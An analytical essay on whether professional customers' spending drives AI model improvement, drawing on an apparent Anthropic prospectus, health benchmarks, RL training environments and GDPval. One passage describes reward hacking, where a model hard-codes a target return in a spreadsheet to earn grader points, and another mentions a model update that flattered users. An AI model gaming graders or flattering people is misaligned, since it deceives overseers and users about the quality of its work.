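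The episode supports Amodei's later, moral argument for business customers better than his argument about capability. The update made the model's manner worse, but OpenAI's tests, which covered mathematics and coding, gave no sign that it had made the model less capable. Professionals enjoy praise too and could just as easily reward it with a click, but a programmer soon finds out when flattering advice about code is wrong, because the code fails.

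Labs can also tune a model to please people who may never become customers. On the website LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes, and labs advertise high rankings. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417, which put it second. That score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that developers couldn't download. Its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emoji.

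LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and changed its own rules. It then tested the version that developers could download, which came 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions of its models. The gap between second and 32nd place suggests that a lab can win a lot of votes by changing how a model talks, but it doesn't show whether the chatty version was any worse at mathematics or code.

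Chatterji and colleagues found a related pattern when they used a language model to judge, from people's next messages, whether they seemed satisfied. For small talk, role play and personal reflection, satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. People seem easiest to please where an answer can't really be wrong, and they notice when code breaks or a picture comes out badly. These ratios are rough, though. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the human raters who helped check this measure barely agreed with one another about who was satisfied, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

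### When users cannot check the answer

Medical questions are the strongest evidence that expert knowledge matters to ordinary users as well as businesses. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July the number had risen to more than 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. ChatGPT's total audience was also growing, so the increase doesn't show that people had noticed better medical answers.

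Many of these people need an accurate answer but can't check it. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs and medical treatments. A patient who gets better may never know whether the treatment helped. Buyers of such goods rely on reputation, or on experts who can judge quality for them.

In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and assigned points to each criterion. Harmful or mistaken statements lose points. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the share of possible points it earns. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 32%, and o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, scored 60%.

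In mid-2025, Plus subscribers had access to both o3 and a newer version of GPT-4o than the one scored here, but on most days most of them didn't use any reasoning model. Some of those who asked about their health could probably have had a much better answer from o3 on the same subscription, but either didn't know it or didn't want to wait. Because they didn't use o3, they gave OpenAI little sign that they valued the model's medical knowledge.

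OpenAI improved its health answers anyway. It announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 after about two years of groundwork, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company opened the feature, now called Health in ChatGPT, to users across the United States in July and lets them connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app.

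The model behind the free service has improved as well. GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users up to a limit, performs about as well as OpenAI's frontier reasoning models on some of its hardest health tests, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is a relative fall, so it could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. OpenAI made these measurements itself, with advice from more than 260 physicians.

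If these figures are roughly right, OpenAI, which has a huge consumer business, made its free model more expert in medicine, where most users can't tell a good answer from a plausible one. The physicians, rather than the users, noticed the improvement. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation, avoid harming people or encourage more questions, and none of those motives requires users to recognise better medical answers. This weakens Amodei's argument, which assumes that a lab has little reason to improve what its customers can't judge.

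This evidence doesn't show that consumers caused the progress. OpenAI also sells to healthcare organisations, which have their own reasons to want accurate medical answers. The free model came close to a standard that the reasoning models had already set, so consumers may partly have received a cheaper version of an ability that OpenAI had developed for other reasons. Answering a worried parent well also takes different skills from the biochemistry in Amodei's example. The model has to recognise an emergency, ask for missing details and explain a test result in plain words, and a drug company designing molecules needs little of that.

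Students are another large group who benefit from accuracy they can't easily judge. Tutoring and teaching account for 10.2% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, and users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages from adults who had given their age. The true share for education is probably higher, because the sample leaves out users who said they were under 18. Someone who asks for an explanation of enzyme kinetics usually doesn't understand the subject, so they can mistake a confident error for a correct explanation.

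Unlike many patients, students often find out later that a chatbot's answer was wrong, when a teacher marks the assignment or an exam goes badly. By then they are unlikely to go back and give the conversation a thumbs-down. A biochemistry student might well notice the improvement in Amodei's example, since it covers the years of study just ahead. But students rarely have much money, and a lab that charged them ten times as much for a better tutor would lose most of them.

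Consumers as a whole value these tools at far more than they pay for them, so low payments are a poor guide to how much they benefit. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, which is the difference between what the tools were worth to people and what they paid. Collis and Brynjolfsson based the estimate on experiments in which people's choices revealed how much access was worth to them. It covers the value of having the tools at all and doesn't measure what anyone would pay to move from one model to a better one.

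## How much more professionals pay for a better model

Amodei's tenfold figure was a guess about one customer, and for more than a year outsiders had little to compare it with. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to publish before it could sell shares, made its finances public in October 2026. The company updated the prospectus on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading later that month, as Revell reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). These numbers deserve more trust than a remark on a podcast because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, although the 2026 figures are unaudited.

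### Who pays

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile for investors that draws on the prospectus. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus revenue for the first nine months.

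| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Most of this money comes from large customers. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. Sacra estimates that the 11,900 customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the year. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each.

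We can use these numbers to redo the earlier comparison between chatbot subscribers and a drug company. If 1% of the small customers noticed a better model and doubled their spending, Anthropic would gain about $92 million a year. If the large customers spent just 10% more, it would gain $2.6 billion. Anthropic therefore has far more to gain from pleasing large customers, even if they pay nowhere near ten times more for a better model. This is partly because it chose to sell to businesses, and the result would be different for a lab with a billion chatbot users.

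Anthropic got 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by usage, and 21% from subscriptions. It calls usage-based billing "pay-for-intelligence", but it bills for tokens, and a customer can use a lot of tokens on work that takes little intelligence. Subscription revenue is a poor measure of consumer spending because it includes business seats and the $100 and $200 monthly plans that heavy users buy.

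Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in those nine months, but the company has come to depend on them less. According to The Indian Express (2026), other customers' share of revenue rose from 64% in the first quarter to 79% in the third, even though each of the top five was spending more than ever. A few very large contracts can't explain such broad growth, because the top five's quarterly spending roughly doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while other customers' spending more than quadrupled, from $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion.

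OpenAI has published much less. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in April 2026, in an interview that WTOP carried, that about 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users "don't pay anything". She said business customers supplied about 20% of revenue when she joined in 2024 and 40% by the time of the interview, and she expected them to supply half by the end of the year. At those shares, if OpenAI's other revenue doubled between 2024 and the interview, its business revenue grew more than fivefold. These figures are better evidence than Anthropic's accounts for the claim that professionals' spending grows fastest, because OpenAI earned most of its revenue from other customers in 2024.

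The two companies' totals are hard to compare. Friar and a colleague have suggested that Anthropic's figures are too high because they include money it must share with the cloud companies that resell Claude. Sales through the resellers Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

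### The same customers spent nine times as much

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in its prospectus, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. That figure is close to Amodei's guess.

*Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an article in the finance chiefs' newsletter OnlyCFO, reproduces the definition. Anthropic takes every customer that spent at least $1 between July and September 2025, excluding subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, whose prices don't rise with use. It adds up what those customers spent between July and September 2026 and divides that by what they spent a year earlier. It counts customers who left as spending nothing and leaves out those who joined later.

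We can use this to estimate how much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. If Pro and Max subscribers supplied a fifth of its $1.38 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, its other customers spent $1.1 billion. Nine times that is nearly $10 billion, or 59% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but existing customers account for a large part of the growth at any plausible share.

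However, they may not have been paying for a smarter model. Suppose Anthropic has three customers. A software company increases its spending from $80,000 in one period to $240,000 in the next because its programmers find that a better model can do more of their work. A bank spends $10,000 on a trial, then $660,000 after giving Claude to thousands of employees. A startup spends $10,000 and then closes. Their total spending rises from $100,000 to $900,000, which is net revenue retention of 900%. Most of the increase comes from the bank, while the software company, the customer most like Pfizer in Amodei's example, only triples its spending.

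The bank could have bought the same rollout even if the model hadn't improved, since Amodei says large companies take years to use what they already have. Or it may have been waiting for a model good enough to trust, in which case part of its $660,000 paid for quality. An average over thousands of customers can't distinguish these cases. OnlyCFO recommends medians over averages for this kind of measure, because a few very fast-growing customers can pull the average far above what is typical.

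Some customers build Claude into their own products, and their bills rise whenever they sign up more users. Others spent more because of the products Anthropic built around the model. Among customers that spent at least $100,000 a year, the share using both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its applications rose from about 30% in late 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A company that adds a coding tool to its existing API use will probably spend more even if the model stays the same.

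Agents also raise spending, because the customer pays for every call to the model. A chatbot answers a question with one call, while an agent fixing a bug may make dozens as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. People use agents partly because better models made such long tasks practical, but that improvement was more in persistence and skill with tools than in expert knowledge of a subject.

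A further 5 to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that it later found were breaking its rules. OnlyCFO thinks most of these were other companies training their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. If so, they paid for Claude because it was among the best models available, but only so that they could replace it with their own.

The accounts also don't show the value of β, the rate at which revenue grows with the cost of training. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold and its spending on computing and infrastructure 4.3-fold, which suggests a β well above 1. But between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue grew by 47% and computing costs by more than 75%, which suggests a β below 1. Both comparisons mix the cost of training with the cost of serving customers,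 and in the third quarter Anthropic also bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

### Cheaper tokens, and many more of them

A customer that pays by use can get a bigger bill because the price per token has risen, it buys more tokens, or it has moved to a more expensive model. Anthropic's list prices per token haven't risen. The table gives the price of a million input tokens, which the customer sends, and a million output tokens, which the model writes.

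| Model | When sold at this price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | mid-2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mid-2025 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | autumn 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026 | $10 | $50 |

In 2025, Opus was Anthropic's most capable line, and Sonnet was cheaper and faster. In little more than a year, the price of Opus fell by 73% and the price of Sonnet by a third. Anthropic has since added Fable for the most demanding long projects, at two and a half times the reduced price of Opus. Amodei had guessed that the price of the most capable models would stay about the same, but even Fable costs a third less per token than Opus did when he gave his interview.

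So if a customer that used Opus 4 in mid-2025 now spends ten times as much on Fable 5.1, the increase comes from volume, because the customer must be buying 15 times as many tokens. If it moved to Opus 5.5 instead, it must be buying more than 37 times as many.

Anthropic's own breakdown of its third-quarter revenue supports the same conclusion. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that higher usage raised revenue, but price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so without these cuts and discounts it would have risen by about $6 billion, or 52%. Some of that increase could have come from customers choosing more expensive models, which would raise revenue even if no prices went up.

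Lower prices can themselves increase usage. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage increase in the amount customers buy when the price falls by 1%. A small price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. When Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025, customers had to buy three times as many tokens for its revenue from Opus to stay the same.

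Anthropic presents that cut as a success. It told investors that quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% afterwards, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), an analysis first published in the Financial Times. This is weak evidence of a high elasticity, because Opus 4.5 was better as well as cheaper, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took off in early 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the $600 million in cuts lowered average prices by about 3.4% while usage grew by 52%. Attributing all of that growth to the cuts would give an absurd elasticity of 15, so usage was plainly growing for other reasons.

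To measure elasticity properly, a lab would have to change the price of an unchanged model for some customers and compare them with customers whose price stayed the same. To measure willingness to pay for quality, it would have to offer the same customers a better model and a worse one, and vary the price gap between the two models.

The price of a piece of work also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and one model may need twice as many as another for the same task. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic said a model it launched in September 2026 completed tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor, and that the company promoted Fable 5.2's cost and speed when it released the model in November. Business customers evidently want these improvements, which are different from the gain in expertise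 that Amodei described.

### Moving to the newest model

Customers switch to better models quickly. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions released in the previous six months. A lab that stopped releasing new models could apparently lose most of its business within a year, which gives labs a strong reason to keep improving their models. OnlyCFO concludes from the same figure that Anthropic's profit margins look better than they are, because the company has to keep paying for research to hold on to its revenue.

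This partly supports Amodei's argument, because customers who pay by use seem to notice and adopt new models. But a customer who moves from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gets a better model at a third of the price, and would switch even if it placed almost no value on the improvement. A lab can be led to do the same research by fear of losing customers or by hope that they will pay ten times as much, but only the higher payments would cover the cost of the next, much larger training run.

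Customers' choices between models on sale at the same time are more informative. In autumn 2026, Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5.1 cost five times as much as Sonnet. Anyone who chose Fable for work that Sonnet could attempt paid a large premium for quality. Anthropic hasn't said in these accounts how its revenue divides between the three, so we can't tell how many customers made that choice or for what work.

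*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows the labs, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mostly to the quality of its models. He says people disliked several of the company's recent Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, professional customers buy less from a lab when its models fall behind, as Amodei's argument requires.

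The timing fits only partly. OpenAI started releasing Astra only in September, so it can't explain July or August. September seems to have been the weakest month. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Growth then recovered, and Anthropic's run rate, which it calculates from the last 28 days of usage and current subscriptions, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic had just released new models, but it had also cut prices, and companies were back from their summer holidays.

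Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. The October recovery is evidence against this, but it is only one month of data. Saturation would matter for Amodei's argument because programmers who already use a model for most of their coding have less reason to spend more on a better one.

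Customers also change labs for reasons unrelated to quality. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### Companies that objected to the bill

By June 2026 some customers were complaining about how much they spent on AI. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Altman told CNBC that concern over cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude.

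A consultant told Axios that a client's finance chief had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that quarter, so the story is hard to believe without more detail. If something like it did happen, it shows that a large bill can reflect a failure to monitor spending rather than willingness to pay.

Bain's result is also weaker than it looks, because a company that uses AI to produce more instead of cutting costs would report small savings even if the model were worth its price. Still, a finance chief who can't find the savings will ask whether a cheaper model would be good enough.

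Mint reported in October that businesses facing higher costs had realised they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks. They increasingly used open-weight models from China for some of their work. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so any cloud company can run it, and competition keeps the price low. Some companies adapt these models for their own products. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

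Cheap models from the large American labs also became more popular. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many labs. In its ranking by tokens processed for one week in August, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from a period of aggressive price cuts, was third and Claude Opus 5 was ninth. The ranking is a poor guide to spending, because a developer may use a hundred times as many tokens on a cheap model and still spend more on the expensive one.

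In September, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* described Anthropic taking a hard line with customers who had used up the tokens they bought in advance, while OpenAI was more flexible. A seller can hold back on discounts like this only if it expects most customers to stay.

The resistance reduced Anthropic's revenue, but the $600 million in price cuts and discounts explains very little of the slowdown in growth. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. Customers who moved work to other companies' models may explain more, but their lost spending is hard to separate from everything else that affected usage. Anthropic still added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue while companies were complaining.

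### Which work is worth the best model

The companies that moved some tasks to cheap models kept others where they were. A company can sensibly decide which tasks to move by counting the cost of failures as well as tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026), a study for investors, calculated this combined cost for a typical business task that an agent carries out. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the more expensive models, completed the task for about $2.56. The cheapest model cost about $5.83, because it failed more often and people had to spend time on each failure.

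Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and fails one time in five, while an expensive one costs $1 and fails one time in twenty. If an employee spends $20 worth of time repairing each failure, the average cost per task is $4.10 with the cheap model and $2.00 with the expensive one. The company would save money by using the expensive model at any price below $3.10 per attempt, which is 31 times the price of the cheap one.

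If repairing a failure takes only $1 worth of time, the cheap model costs 30 cents per task and the expensive one $1.05, so the company should switch to the cheap one. The two cost the same when a failure costs $6. We therefore expect companies to keep the best models for work such as changing a large piece of software, where a mistake can take hours to find, and to move tasks such as sorting emails to cheaper ones.

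The comparison also depends on how good the cheap model is. If it improves and fails only one time in ten, and each failure costs $20, the most the company should pay for the expensive model falls from $3.10 to $1.10, even though that model is as good as before. The Financial Times noted that cheaper models had improved rapidly during 2026. Professionals pay for a model's lead over the next best option, so as cheaper models improve, a lab has to keep improving its own model to charge the same premium. This gives labs a reason to improve models quickly, but it also limits what they earn from each improvement.

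PitchBook's ranking depends heavily on how it valued people's time, and a company with cheaper staff or better automatic checks could reach the opposite result. The ranking also seems at odds with Mowshowitz's remark that people disliked Opus 4.8, though a model can be the best value on a standard task and still annoy the people who use it every day.

The work behind much of Anthropic's growth fits the calculation fairly well. Hindustan Times attributes much of that growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, and the Financial Times described Anthropic and its rivals as still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond coding. Software failures are expensive and programmers soon discover them, so a company can see how much a better model saves it.

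Sacra expects scientific research to become a market for Anthropic, but notes that the company hasn't disclosed any commercially significant revenue from it. Almost all of the ninefold rise in spending by existing customers could have come from companies that wanted more software written, so the rise can't confirm the Pfizer example in biochemistry.

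## How customers' demand reaches model training

A company that pays for Claude or ChatGPT can affect the next model in several ways. Its payments can fund research. The lab can also build training tasks that resemble the company's work, test models on similar work, or learn from failures that occur when people use the product. The lab decides how to use the money or information, and it may choose something the customer never asked for.

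### Money

Anthropic's prospectus discloses how much the company spent on computing and how it used some of that computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how it used the rest.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Disclosed |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
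| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Estimated |

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and staff use of Claude took at least 66%, and the prospectus doesn't divide that share further.

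In the first half of 2025, this research computing cost slightly more than customers paid in total, so investors had to cover it. A year later, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after serving its customers, more than twice the estimated cost of research computing. It also had to pay staff and the cloud companies that resell Claude, and it made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times. Customers' payments therefore covered about 96% of its operating costs, including research. This is good evidence for one part of Amodei's argument, that professionals' money can sustain a frontier lab's research.

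Customers' money takes a long time to become a larger training run, though, because labs order computing power well ahead. Anthropic told investors that the capacity it was using in 2026 came from purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier, so its supply "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". When it placed those orders, its revenue was a small fraction of what it later became, so it was relying on investors and its own sales forecast.

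Anthropic's new computing orders depend even more on forecast demand. Tom's Hardware puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average, while revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Today's customers help fund those deals mainly because investors and suppliers take their spending as evidence that more customers will follow. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so most of its investors' money is also meant to pay for future computing.

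In the short run, more demand could even slow research. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and it runs everything on one shared pool of chips, so a chip processing a bank's request is unavailable for an experiment. Rao said Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of computing for model development, which limits this effect, but the company doesn't disclose how it divides the rest.

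Revenue also doesn't determine what the researchers work on. If a drug company and a video game studio each pay Anthropic $1 million, Anthropic can spend the combined $2 million on better coding or on abilities it wants for itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using its models to build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If so, professional customers would be funding faster progress in a direction Anthropic had chosen for its own reasons.

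### From a banker's spreadsheet to a training task

Customers' work has a more direct effect on a model when a lab turns it into tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). The lab needs an RL environment, a simulated workplace where the model can take actions such as opening files, running code or clicking buttons. Each task has written instructions and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the result.

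For an early 2026 article in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and at the startups that sell them environments. One example is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the data service that financial traders use, where the model has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. Another is a copy of Excel, where the model has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. A single copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

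OpenAI recruited more than 100 former investment bankers to produce material for this kind of training, in a project code-named Mercury. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes the work, based on documents and a person familiar with it. Applicants talk to an AI chatbot for about 20 minutes, take a test on financial statements and then build a financial model, a spreadsheet that projects what a deal will earn. Those who pass receive $150 an hour and submit about one model a week, for deals such as restructurings and stock market listings.

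For each deal, the banker writes instructions in simple terms and then carries them out in Excel. The spreadsheet has to follow industry conventions, down to margin sizes and italics for percentages. A reviewer comments, the banker corrects any problems, and the finished work goes into OpenAI's systems.

El Chmouri's account ends there, and OpenAI hasn't described what happens next, but a lab could train on such a spreadsheet by writing a grader based on it. In an invented example, the task is to model the purchase of a company with borrowed money, and the banker's spreadsheet gives the buyers a return of 18.4% a year. The lab's grader awards ten points: four for reaching 18.4%, three for a balance sheet that balances in every year, two for repaying the debt as the loan terms require, and one for formatting.

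The model attempts the task 64 times. Sixty-three attempts earn three points each and one earns all ten, so the average is about 3.1. Training then makes the choices in the ten-point attempt more likely and those in the others slightly less likely. If all 64 had earned the same score, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the lab might replace that task with a harder one.

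A model can also learn to earn the points without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In the example, it might calculate the return elsewhere and type 18.4% into the cell as a plain number. That earns four points, but the spreadsheet is useless to a bank because the return doesn't update when the interest rate changes. The lab could fix this by having the grader change the interest rate and check that the return changes too. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

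Banks don't have to ask for this training for it to happen. OpenAI decided that investment banking was worth teaching to its models, and outside suppliers recruited and paid the experts. In October 2025, when this was happening, OpenAI still earned most of its revenue from consumers. It was apparently responding to what banks might pay in future. This is consistent with demand-pull, but not with the idea that a lab has to focus on business customers to have this incentive.

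The new model was good at investment-banking modelling, and may have improved on earlier models. In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT‑5.5 and reported that it scored 88.5% on the company's own set of these tasks (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The tasks are private and the bankers' work was one influence among many, so the score doesn't show how much Project Mercury contributed.

### What labs buy

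Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. Eight hours of a banker's work on a spreadsheet, at $150 an hour, would cost $1,200, which is within the usual range. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee had heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the workplace chat service Slack. Labs pay four or five times as much for a task or an environment that no rival can buy.

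Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing counted only contracts with sellers of coding and computer-use environments, and said those contracts were growing fast. The $1 billion was planned spending, and neither figure is audited.

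Even $1 billion a year would be only about a twelfth of Anthropic's annualized spending on research computing in the first half of 2026. Computing and tasks also depend on each other. Mechanize, a startup that sells training environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing to train on each task, so a badly designed $200 task can waste computing worth far more than the task itself cost. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize predicts that labs will spend more on each task as they spend more on computing, a change from which it would profit.

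Buying human work for training is an established practice. Scale AI, which supplied several labs, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. But the kind of worker has changed. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowd workers to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Mercor makes money from finding such experts, but the bankers' wages in Project Mercury are consistent with its account.

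The subjects of the training tasks are better evidence about direction than the cost of the tasks. Mathematics and code came first because programs can check them. By early 2026, demand for mathematics tasks seemed to be shrinking, while demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records was growing quickly. A founder who sells training environments told Barber and Denain that labs care most about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that such office work is both.

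Customers' willingness to pay affects only the first of those conditions. The second can take a lot of work, as it has in law. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has written a benchmark of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Each task comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets. According to *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, three judges check each answer against every criterion. The current version also compares answers with the source documents and gives no credit to an answer that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion, which suggests that the first version missed such errors.

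Harvey's benchmark tests models, but a lab could use the same method to score a model's attempts during training. Rubrics measure whether an answer identifies the right clause and case more reliably than they measure whether it is persuasive. Training would therefore improve the parts of legal work that lawyers can write down as criteria, whether or not clients pay most for those parts.

Environments also fail for more ordinary reasons. One researcher complained that many sellers have an AI copy a website and deliver a version full of bugs. Others said that experts were easier to find than to manage, because contractors paid by the task may have a chatbot do it. A lab can avoid some of these problems by working with the company that makes the software. Barber and Denain think partnerships such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping probably include help with tasks or environments,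 which would give some customers a direct part in training.

### GDPval and the value of ordinary jobs

A lab that wants to sell to professionals also needs to know how well its model does their work. OpenAI built a benchmark for this, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. People in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

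Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product the professional made in response. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its main results.

To score a model, OpenAI gave experts in the same occupation the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the human's, and asked them to rank them. Each model answered every task three times and three experts judged each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models had recognisable habits, and Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

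Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, although OpenAI designed the test. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human's. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model can score above 50% even when experts prefer the human's work more often. For example, a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% scores 55%.

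Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Arora (2025) reported in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Such a benchmark can influence training by showing researchers what to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and that more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. They added instructions to check its documents as images before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with terrible formatting fell from 86% to 64%. Together these changes raised the model's success rate by five percentage points. The researchers changed only the instructions, but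 suggested that training could make a model check its work just as carefully.

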